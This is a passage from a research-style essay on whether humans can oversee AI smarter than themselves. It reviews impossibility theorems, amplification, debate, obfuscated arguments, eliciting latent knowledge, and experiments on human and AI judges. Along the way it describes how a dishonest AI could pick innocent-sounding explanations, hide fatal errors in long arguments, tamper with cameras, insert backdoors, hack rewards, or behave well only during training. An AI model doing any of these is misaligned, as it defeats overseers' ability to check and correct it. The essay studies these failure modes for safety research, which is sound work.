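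### Charlesworth's theorem about comprehension

The computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth proved a theorem that is more directly about understanding. It concerns an agent A, which can be a person, a team or a machine, and software S that is meant to answer questions about whether programs finish. Roughly, if A can correctly deduce certain facts about how reliable S is, then A can also deduce that S lacks A's ability to answer such questions.

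A must be able to deduce, for every program, whether S gives a wrong answer about it. Charlesworth's proof then uses a program S′, built from S, that runs forever if S predicts it will finish and finishes if S predicts it will run forever. If S never answers, S′ also runs forever, because it keeps waiting for the prediction. An agent that knows enough about S can work out which of these will happen, so it can correctly answer a question that S can't.

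It follows that no software can comprehend itself in this sense, because it would have to conclude that it lacked its own abilities. Nor could people comprehend an AI that correctly answered every such question that people could answer. But this standard of comprehension is far higher than oversight often requires, because A has to be right about S's answers on infinitely many programs, while an overseer often needs to know only whether one answer is right. The theorem also doesn't account for speed of thought, so it has no bearing on whether an overseer could meet a deadline.

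In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, Charlesworth (2019) presents a later theorem that doesn't require anyone's deductions to be correct. It states that either no computer program can accurately simulate an agent's responses, or the agent can't correctly answer a specific question about whether a program finishes. He applies this to any finite group of people and concludes that they could never fully master a program that accurately simulated them.

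This seems right, but the blind spot may not matter much. If Ann is asked to answer yes or no to the question "Will you answer no?", she will be wrong whichever she chooses, although anyone watching can see what the correct answer was. Charlesworth's question is more sophisticated, but it also makes the agent fail by depending on the agent's own response. An AI's drug design or proof would rarely depend on such a question about its overseers.

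### Yampolskiy's two claims

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, makes much broader claims in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He presents two of them as impossibility results. Unexplainability means that certain AI decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both "100% accurate and comprehensible". Incomprehensibility means that no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions.

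One of his examples is an AI that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. An explanation that mentions only the two most important facts leaves out the other 98. One that includes all hundred and the network's weights would be accurate but useless. He supports this with a fact about data compression. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He infers that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the entire model.

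The compression fact is true, but an explanation doesn't have to reproduce the model. "The bank would have approved the loan if your income had been £5,000 higher" could be perfectly accurate, even though it leaves a lot out. Yampolskiy's own chess example also weakens his argument. He says a program could explain a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This justifies the move completely without describing how the program found it, and an overseer often needs only the justification.

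To support his claim of incomprehensibility, he argues that a justification could be too long or complex for anyone to understand. Some proofs are too long to read, but an interactive proof lets a checker verify a claim without reading the full proof. He also suggests that a concept could require an IQ above 250, higher than anyone has scored. But IQ tests compare people with one another, and nobody has shown how to measure the IQ that a concept requires.

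A table in Brcic and Yampolskiy's 2021 survey lists both claims as not proven, and Rice's theorem and Charlesworth's result as proven. They explain that the 2019 arguments treat an explanation as a proof, don't specify what its accuracy is measured against, and define understanding only vaguely. Since Yampolskiy is an author of both papers, it is fair to treat his two claims as conjectures.

The survey also argues, though it only sketches a proof, that several explanations will fit what a checker can see unless the checker has a full record of how the AI reached its decision. A dishonest AI can pick the explanation that sounds most innocent, and the better it understands the checker, the better it can choose. This is a good reason to prefer interactive proofs to explanations where both are available, because in an interactive proof the checker decides what the AI has to answer.

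### Claims that nobody can state formally

The main condition on all the positive results is that somebody must state the claim formally. In the sum-check protocol, the checker has the exact formula for g and ends by calculating g(5, 7) from it. The claim "This plan is safe" has no such formula, and to write one, somebody would first have to specify what counts as harm, how long to wait for it and how the world would respond to the plan.

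*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) lists more than thirty definitions of the problem of controlling AI and related ideas, ranging from AI "doing the right thing" to conditions on mathematical functions that represent preferences. Yampolskiy calls safety and security "fuzzy concepts" and observes that they are very hard to measure even in ordinary software. But he accepts that anyone can verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, because the game's rules are precise and the program can't do anything else.

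An overseer can replace a vague claim with a precise one, such as "in this model of the atmosphere, the gas never exceeds this concentration". A proof of the precise claim would apply only to the model, which may leave out whatever goes wrong in practice. For example, a flawless proof in 1930 that chlorofluorocarbons wouldn't poison anyone would not have covered damage to the ozone layer.

Important claims can often be stated precisely in mathematics, cryptography and some software. For example, an overseer might want to know that a program never changes files outside its own folder. Most plans in medicine, business or politics have no formal statement that captures what people want from them. Debate between two AIs is an attempt to extend interactive proofs to such plans, with a person's judgement replacing the final calculation.

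## Whether debate and teams of people can reach any reasoning

When a plan has no formal statement, a person has to judge the reasoning behind it. A well-organised team might be able to do this even if one person can't. In *Towards formalizing universality*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks whether a large enough team could carry out any reasoning, however complicated, or whether there are "kinds of reasoning that work but which humans fundamentally can't understand". He thinks two oversight schemes, amplification and debate, depend on the answer.

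### Amplification and HCH

Suppose Ann has one hour to find out whether caffeine helps students learn, an example adapted from the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*. She can't read all the research in that time, but she can split the question into smaller ones:

- Which studies gave caffeine to a randomly chosen group of students and compared them with others?
- Which of those ran for at least six weeks and measured exam results?
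- Do any of them have obvious flaws?
- What do the remaining studies show when someone combines their results?

Ann gives each question to a copy of herself, who also has an hour and can consult more copies. The copy looking for flaws might pass each study to a different copy, who might ask others whether many students dropped out or whether the statistics are right. Each copy reports back to whoever asked, and Ann combines the answers she receives.

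HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised version of this in which copies can consult further copies to any depth. If every copy asks ten questions, there are 100,000 copies five levels below Ann. In amplification, developers try to approximate such a tree with AI. They first train a model to answer questions as Ann would alone. Ann then uses many copies of the model to help with harder questions, and the developers train a new model to imitate Ann and her helpers together. Each round should produce a model whose answers resemble those of a slightly deeper tree.

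Nobody in the tree has to follow the whole argument, but each person has to understand their own question, choose smaller questions that would settle it, and see what the answers imply. If people were cognitively closed to a concept, neither Ann nor her copies could do this for a question about it, so adding more copies wouldn't help.

The copies could instead carry out an AI's program by hand, each doing a little of the arithmetic, but they would understand the AI's reasoning no better than the man in Searle's room understands Chinese. They would also reproduce any mistake or deception in the AI's answer, so they would have no new reason to believe it.

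### What it would take for a team to know everything an AI knows

Christiano wants to define what it means for a team to be at least as well informed as the AI it oversees. He calls this condition ascription universality, because it involves ascribing beliefs to computer programs, and he defines it in four steps.

1. Find out what the team believes by asking it.
2. Ascribe beliefs to the AI in every reasonable way, since it may not answer honestly. For example, one can assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves what it believes about the position.
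3. Compare the two sets of beliefs. The team is better informed, from some observer's point of view, if an observer who learned about both sets would always adopt the team's estimate.
4. Give the team more resources when it has to judge a more complex AI, since no fixed team could be better informed than every possible program.

Teams that grow in this way are ascription universal if they are better informed than any program they have to judge, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs. A way of ascribing beliefs isn't reasonable if the difficult reasoning happens in the ascription rather than in the program. For example, a program that answers "yes" to every question doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, even though it gives the right answer.

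It may seem simpler to require that the team's estimates are always more accurate, but nobody could meet that standard. Suppose a face-down card is the ace of spades. Someone who learns that it is black knows more than before, but their estimate of the chance that it is a club rises from 1/4 to 1/2, which is further from the truth. Christiano therefore defines "better informed" in terms of trust:

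E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

Here E stands for the observer's expectations, E₁ for the team's and E₂ for the AI's. X is any quantity with upper and lower limits, and Φ is any simple fact about what the team and the AI believe. Suppose the observer hears that the team puts the chance of a drug damaging the liver at 30%, while the AI's behaviour implies that it puts the chance at 80%. If the equation holds, the observer's estimate becomes 30%. That makes sense only if the observer thinks the team has already accounted for whatever led the AI to 80%.

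Christiano describes an idealised version, in which the team's resources depend only on how complex the AI is, and a practical one, in which the team can also examine the AI's workings. In both, he wants the team to need only slightly more resources than the AI, since an overseer who needed a million times as much computing power would be of little use.

### Why an overseer needs this, and what could go wrong

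Developers often train an AI by scoring its actions, so the overseer who gives the scores has to notice whatever the AI has noticed. Christiano calls this problem informed oversight. An overseer who is more intelligent than an AI can still praise a story that the AI copied from a book the overseer has never read. If an AI designs a computer with a secret backdoor and the overseer sees only a fast computer, a high score will train the AI to build in more backdoors.

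Universality would solve this. Suppose the overseer scores each action by how well they expect it to turn out, and the AI chooses the action with the highest score. If we trust the overseer's expectations over the AI's and our own, we should expect the AI's choice to be the best available. This argument covers only the behaviour the overseer scores. An AI could still behave well throughout training, then act differently after seeing a signal that was absent from training.

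Some objections concern the definition, which depends on whom an observer would trust, so a team that was merely persuasive might satisfy it. Christiano accepts that Google's engineers could regard their overseer as universal while their users did not. A commenter on his post asks why we should be reassured by the judgement of an observer who knows less than we do. Christiano replies that if an AI looks safe to people who don't know much chemistry, we should be fairly happy, even though it might cause a disaster that a chemist would have predicted. This is not very reassuring, because a superhuman AI's advantage may lie in the subjects its observers know least about. He adds that he expects the definition to change before anyone relies on it.

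Another commenter doubts that anyone can deduce an AI's beliefs from its behaviour. Someone who makes mistakes may act just like someone with different beliefs, so an interpreter has to assume what counts as a mistake. Christiano avoids choosing one interpretation by requiring the team to do better than all the reasonable ones. But he can't say exactly which interpretations are reasonable and calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition.

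He is more worried about programs that work well for no reason anyone can see. In his example, a program forecasts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers. Of all the tables that satisfy certain constraints, it picks the one that maximises a particular formula. Each row stands for some fact about the world, but nobody has labelled the rows. A search through many programs produced this one, and its forecasts are usually right.

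A team could easily learn from the record that the forecasts are good. But to learn what information the program bases them on, the team would have to work out what the table's rows mean. Christiano suggests searching for an interpretation that explains both why the table obeys its constraints and why the forecasts succeed. He hopes this search would be about as hard as the search that found the program, but calls the discussion "pretty speculative".

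Cognitive closure would matter most here. If a row stood for something no human could conceive of, the team would never interpret it correctly, because every interpretation it tried would use human concepts. The team could rely on the forecasts because of their track record, but it couldn't tell whether the program also contained information about something terrible that no one had asked it to forecast.

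### Universal teams and universal explainers

Deutsch uses "universality" to describe what a person could come to understand given unlimited time, while Christiano uses it to describe what a team can report under a fixed procedure, with a budget not much larger than the AI's. Christiano would also limit what each team member sees, because he thinks people who receive arbitrary, complicated messages are likely to behave badly.

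Deutsch could therefore be right even if HCH is not universal. Suppose an AI's argument uses a concept that takes ten years to learn. Any one of us could learn it eventually, but each of Ann's copies has only an hour. The copies can leave notes for one another, but each note has to make sense to a copy that has just started.

HCH could also be universal even if Deutsch were wrong. Christiano's definition depends only on the team's answers, so no single member has to understand them. McGinn defined closure for a type of mind, and a tree of 100,000 people isn't obviously a mind of the human type. Proof that individuals are closed to some concept would be a reason to doubt that a team could use it, but wouldn't rule it out.

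### How debate works

In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides who wins. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a company's software. A second AI says that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI goes through the function line by line to show that the value is right. The second AI objects to a line that uses a library of ready-made code, and the first quotes the library's manual. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library from the one in the manual. The judge can look up the version in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

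Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this scheme in 2018. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to a polynomial amount of work can correctly decide any question in PSPACE. The idea is to keep halving the disagreement. Suppose a computer ran for 2⁴⁰ steps, or about a trillion, and Alice claims that it ended by printing "yes". She tells the judge what was in its memory halfway through. If she is lying about the result, her account of at least one half of the run is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then describes the memory halfway through that half, and so on. After 40 rounds they disagree about only one step, which the judge can check.

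A single prover can convince a weak checker of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the classical methods need an explicit mathematical description of the whole calculation, according to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026). Debate still works if some steps are questions that a person has to answer because nobody can calculate the answer from a formula, such as "Is this clause of the contract fair?"

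The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out a calculation made of simple logical operations and Bob points to one he says is wrong. With about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one Bob means and three more to check it. This method also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

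In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, AI researcher Samuel Bowman describes the hope that whenever people rely on an AI's answer, debate will ultimately have provided some context in which a human "fully understood why that answer is correct". The judge has to understand the last claim in the debate, and someone has to confirm at each stage that the smaller claims would settle the larger one. But the argument needn't resemble the AI's own reasoning, just as a forced checkmate justifies a chess move no matter how the program found it.

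If every good argument for an answer depended on a concept that was closed to people, an honest debater would have no good argument that the judge could understand. A cautious judge would then reject correct answers, and a less cautious one would have to guess. Even without closure, debaters with limited computing power may be unable to show the judge where an argument goes wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

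In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. They worked with people playing the debaters and judges, and they could construct such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

Their logical example shows how to do it. Suppose Alice wants to defend the false claim F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as not, as far as either debater can tell. She then makes two claims:

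- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way, using new statements that are also even bets. After ten rounds of splitting, she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false. Bob knows there is an error, but if he picks a claim at random for the judge to check, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

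The same can happen with factoring. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a quick test proves is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. If Alice claims it is prime, she can say that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but if he could always tell which, he could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

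A judge can't simply reject an argument whenever the critic says it has a flaw but can't locate it. An honest argument may also have 1,024 steps, all of them necessary, and a dishonest critic can claim that one step must be wrong without saying which. Whether the argument is flawed or sound, the judge sees a long argument in which every step they check seems fine.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. In complexity-theory terms, debaters with limited computing power can justify only conclusions in MA, the class of problems where a checker can test a reasonably short written proof using random choices. This is a big step down from PSPACE, and it undermines the main advantage of debate, which was that nobody would have to write out the whole argument.

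Amplification has the same weakness. Ann's helpers may split a question into smaller ones that they can't answer reliably, and she can't always tell whether the resulting tree of questions is good without going through all of it.

This can cause trouble even if the AI is honest. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can be justifiably confident of many things they couldn't prove to a layperson step by step. A physicist may trust a way of setting up a problem because it has worked hundreds of times. If she had to argue without her concepts, the argument might become so long that she could no longer spot a mistake in it. So debate could fail because an AI's concepts take too long to explain, even if people could learn all of them.

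### Debates between AIs with limited computing power

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras tried to remove the assumption of unlimited computing power in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her work, including her predictions of what a person would say wherever the task calls for human judgement. Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks it. To review the caffeine research, Alice would record a verdict on every study, but a person might have to judge only one. Because Alice has to write out every step, she can't hide an error behind hard sub-questions.

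The protocol assumes that the task breaks down into steps that people can judge, and that there are few enough for Alice to write them all down. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers the objection that some computations may not break down this way. It replies that human judgement and AI are both computations, and that on a standard assumption any computer can imitate any other without becoming exponentially slower. The post accepts that the human version could still be far too long. For example, if it took the square of the AI's number of steps, a million steps would become a trillion.

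This answer resembles the hardware half of Deutsch's argument and has the same gap. Checking every multiplication inside a neural network would show only that the answer came from that network. To debate whether a plan is safe, Alice needs steps about safety, and closure could mean that there are none.

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and his co-authors introduced in 2025, lets Alice leave most of the argument unwritten. She splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, where his estimate is off by only ten percentage points, so she gains little and can no longer win just because Bob can't find the error.

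An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to her own sub-claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities don't have a large effect on the conclusion. Bob may also need much more computing power than Alice. The bound on his work contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where *q* is the number of sub-claims at each stage. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion. The guarantee that a dishonest Alice will lose applies only on average over many questions.

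Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a corrected version of this paper in July 2026 because the original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers who joined as authors had found and fixed the error. Overseers who rely on such theorems also rely on other people to check them, which can take a year.

### Why the argument has to be robust

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, explain stability using a vote among published papers. Suppose Alice claims a majority because 66 of the 99 papers on some question support her. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support her, so she has misreported at least 17 of the 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and has about a one in four chance of exposing her. But if she claims exactly 50 papers, one misreported paper could change the result, and Bob's chance may be only 1 in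 50.

In their protocol, Bob wins if he can show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that one. Suppose the argument has five levels, each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, and Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false sub-claim at each level. Checking the whole argument would mean judging 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. A single debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, so 5,000 debates, each requiring only one human judgement, would expose it with more than 99% probability.

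This improves on the 2025 protocol because it works for every individual question and Bob never needs to know which sub-claims are false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can consult but not look inside. The methods behind IP = PSPACE escape this limit, but using them here would require someone to "read the code" of human judgement.

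Chen and colleagues use robustness without a second debater. They doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic, since it requires two equally able AIs with proper incentives to oppose each other, and one of them must be truthful. In their protocols, a single AI proves that it carried out a task correctly, and the overseer spot-checks its predictions of human judgement. This works if the result would not change even if a small fraction of those judgements were wrong. The number of spot checks depends mainly on that fraction, so a very long task may need few more checks than a short one.

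Many of the claims that overseers care about are not robust. One bad step can ruin a mathematical proof, and one clause can change the effect of a law. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* mentions Robert Moses, an unelected New York official. He drafted laws in which a few key phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed them didn't realise it. The claim "nothing in this law is dangerous" is true only if every phrase is harmless, so a random check would probably have missed the problem. A protocol that requires robustness would reject the claim even when it was true. That is safer than accepting a false claim, but the overseer still wouldn't know whether the law was dangerous.

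### Mistakes by the judge

All these theorems describe what happens once the debaters know how to win, but an AI has to learn that from the judge's verdicts. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues study how many wrong answers the AI gives while it learns in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). In some of their examples, debaters who oppose each other never learn the right answers, while debaters who cooperate learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

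They also show that a judge's errors can multiply. For any number *d* above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but on which every learner may have to make a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the learner's error rate can eventually fall to about that of the labels. These are worst cases, and real debates may go better. But if closure made judges guess on even a few questions, the AI could learn wrong answers to many more.

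Lechner and colleagues also question the assumption that an AI's advantage over people is mainly computing power. They suggest that when an AI seems to solve an intractable problem, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by finding patterns in data. Debate is suited to the first kind. If an AI has learned from a billion examples that something is likely, it may have no argument for that conclusion, so the overseer needs another way to find out what it has learned.

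### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Another program uses these predictions to choose actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions might tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really going on. The AI may "know" about the tampering, because it has to take the tampering into account to predict the footage. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the AI to tell us what it knows.

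The obvious method is to ask the AI questions and reward correct answers, but this could produce either of two systems, which *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes using the original report's terms. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's own picture of the world contains, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Suppose developers ask whether anyone in a room is hurt, and use only footage they can interpret correctly. Both systems will give the same answers and earn the same rewards. They will disagree when someone has tampered with the camera so well that the developers can't tell, but then the developers don't know the right answer, so they can't reward it.

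Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies only on feedback about an AI's behaviour can guarantee an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Such training might still produce an honest AI most of the time, and the theorem does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites research that found signs of truth and falsehood inside language models without human labels, which is some reason to hope that such methods could work.

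Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that carries a camera and a laser scanner. Its operator receives all the same data as the drone's AI but can't make sense of the scanner's cloud of points, which the AI can use to tell the size and shape of nearby objects. In Rost's terms, the data are incomprehensible to the operator but not opaque, so better access wouldn't help.

In this example the AI's knowledge is at least easy to put into words, such as "there is a wall two metres ahead". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the original report, says the core difficulty is learning to translate between the AI's model of the world and a human's. The translation may be short if the AI represents the world in terms of walls and people, but it could be very complicated if the AI uses unfamiliar concepts. In that case, training might favour a human simulator, which is easier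 to learn because it needs only a good model of what people believe.

ELK doesn't require people to follow the AI's reasoning, but they do have to understand the questions and answers, and know the truth in enough cases to train on. If the AI knew something that people couldn't conceive of, even a perfect direct translator couldn't fully express it. But in the abstract of a talk that Gerlach posted as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that ELK would solve much of the problem of making powerful AI safe to use even if it worked only where it was clear what the AI knew and how to describe it.

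That seems plausible, because an overseer usually cares most about consequences, and people can often understand these without understanding their causes. In 1930 an honest AI could have warned that chlorofluorocarbons would eventually cause more skin cancer, and anyone would have understood the warning without knowing the chemistry of the upper atmosphere. But they would have had no quick way to check it, so they would have needed good reason to think the AI was a direct translator.

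## Experiments on people judging the answers of stronger AI

The theory of debate assumes that a judge can usually settle the last small disagreement correctly, and researchers have begun to test whether people can. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with 507 people who weren't experts in the subjects debated. Each judge read two statements about a little-known development, such as supersonic aircraft policy or mirror life (hypothetical organisms made from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules), and chose the one they thought was true. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for one statement each, in three rounds of at most 100 words a side, and the judge chose again.

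Before the debate, 38 of the 92 judges (41.3%) chose correctly, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) did. The improvement is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% expected from random guessing. If all 92 had guessed at random, there would be about a 9% chance of 53 or more being right. So debate clearly moved people away from false beliefs, but there is only weak evidence that it left them able to recognise the truth.

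In an arrangement researchers call consultancy, another group questioned a single AI that argued for one of the statements, which was true half the time. This didn't improve accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that everyday use of an AI has the same structure. However, a model that chooses its own answer is normally right more than half the time.

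Judges did best when Carro and colleagues pooled their votes after the debate and gave more weight to those of confident judges, which raised the groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not help. When individual judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% of their verdicts were right, compared with 61.3% of all individual verdicts. But judges were that confident in only about a quarter of their verdicts, so an overseer who trusted only those would need another way to decide the rest.

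People also have to judge claims they already hold strong views about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources, played either the debaters or a single adviser. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser. The adviser did the most harm when it argued for a falsehood to judges who had started with the correct answer. They abandoned that answer in about half of those 140 sessions.

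### Earlier trials, and what debate adds

The most encouraging result for debate comes from an older paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), in which people judged answers to questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI debaters could read. Judges chose the correct one of two answers 60% of the time with no help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with debate. In an earlier study, people who could read the stories scored 89%.

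Khan and colleagues also tested more persuasive AIs, with a language model as the judge. More persuasive advisers made the judge less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate, because the debaters improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. If this held generally, overseers could welcome more persuasive AIs as long as they argued opposing sides.

However, the debaters in this trial had a tool that marked a quotation as verified if it matched the story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story, and the judge would have had no way to detect it. The judges had to decide what some passages implied, but they knew the passages were genuine. An overseer reading an AI's argument about an unfamiliar branch of chemistry may have no such assurance about any of it.

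Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker language models in place of human judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but consultancy is an easy baseline because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. On tasks where no text was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

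More recently, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal used weak model judges on code and logic problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)*. The judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. According to Carro and colleagues' review of this work, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A summary of the results, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports that most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and that removing the rebuttals made almost no difference. It advises developers to find out whether the judge verifies a criticism or simply believes it. For example, a judge told that a program fails on an empty list could run the program on one instead of relying on the critic.

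Carro and colleagues also ran their debates with AI models as judges, and the results varied widely between models. Accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but fell from 72.3% to 47.5% for Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. Results from AI judges are therefore a poor guide to how people would do, and probably vice versa.

Developers may still want AI judges for training, where people would be too slow. Kenton and another team report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF (2026)* that an AI trained through debate exploited flaws in its grading less than one trained on ordinary AI feedback. They instruct the judge to mark a mathematical solution wrong if it relies on an advanced theorem without proving it, because the AI might have invented the theorem. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the judge will also reject correct work that depends on a real theorem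 the judge doesn't know.

### One person with one AI

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right, and they had advice on how to cross-examine it. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the AI. But the AI's answers were right 75% of the time, so the participants would have scored higher by copying them.

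Some participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them less deferential, and they did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but their overall accuracy was no higher than the other group's. Across the experiment, 72 conversations ended with a correct answer although the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, people got the AI to contradict itself or worked out the truth by combining several of its replies. An overseer can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, so looking for contradictions is a promising method. It will work less well as AIs become more consistent, including in their mistakes.

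In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people talking to a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to be right. They suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. That strategy beats the AI only as long as people know the answers to some questions the AI gets wrong, and it doesn't involve judging the AI's reasoning. In a further experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

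*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) examines how much people can still add to an AI's judgement. More than 420 people answered questions that tested knowledge, reading, fact-checking and the detection of deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 68.9% right, while the majority human answer to each question was right 49.9% of the time. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Choosing the correct answer whenever either side had it would have scored about 78%, but rules based on how confident each side was reached only 69.3%.

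Xu and colleagues then focused on questions where the model was unsure. When people saw its two likeliest answers with explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions. They didn't become significantly better at questions where the suggestions were wrong, which are the errors an overseer needs to catch.

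Xu and colleagues also tried a simple method related to amplification, in which the model split each question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long passages but did not raise it on the tests of deception. They suspect that the model had broken down the topic of a conversation instead of the question of whether someone in it was being deceptive. This mistake was unintentional, but an AI that chooses the sub-questions also determines what its overseer looks at.

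People do better on some tasks. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments (2026)* studied people checking the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when a defendant never responds to a lawsuit. The AI did better than unaided people on every requirement, but people who used it did better than the AI alone on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes. This is probably because each requirement is a narrow question that a reviewer can settle by looking at the documents.

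Programming also allows checks of this kind, but people have to choose the right ones. In *Looks Fine to Me (2026)*, 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible sign. Participants were often highly confident even when they had missed a defect. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of it but misread it.

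### Success rates as the gap grows

A method that works for a slightly stronger AI may fail for a much stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with games between language models, in which one model acts as overseer and another tries to defeat it. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. If the overseer's rating in a game is E₁ and its opponent's is E₂, the overseer's chance of winning is:

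1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

The chance is 50% when the ratings are equal, about 24% when the overseer is 200 points behind, and 9% when it is 400 points behind.

A model also has a rating for general ability, and greater general ability doesn't help both sides equally. In one game, a model hides a fault in a program and the overseer inspects the code. Stronger models were much better at producing faults that worked, but stronger overseers were only slightly better at finding them. In debate, by contrast, stronger overseers were better judges, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

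Engels and colleagues also studied a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. The chain works only if every step does, so two steps that each succeed 70% of the time give only a 49% chance of success. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimate that such oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding a secret traitor), 10.0% for hidden faults in code and 9.4% in a role-played attempt to escape from a company. Even the debate figure is poor, since a judge could pick the right side half the time by guessing. All four rates fall further for stronger systems.

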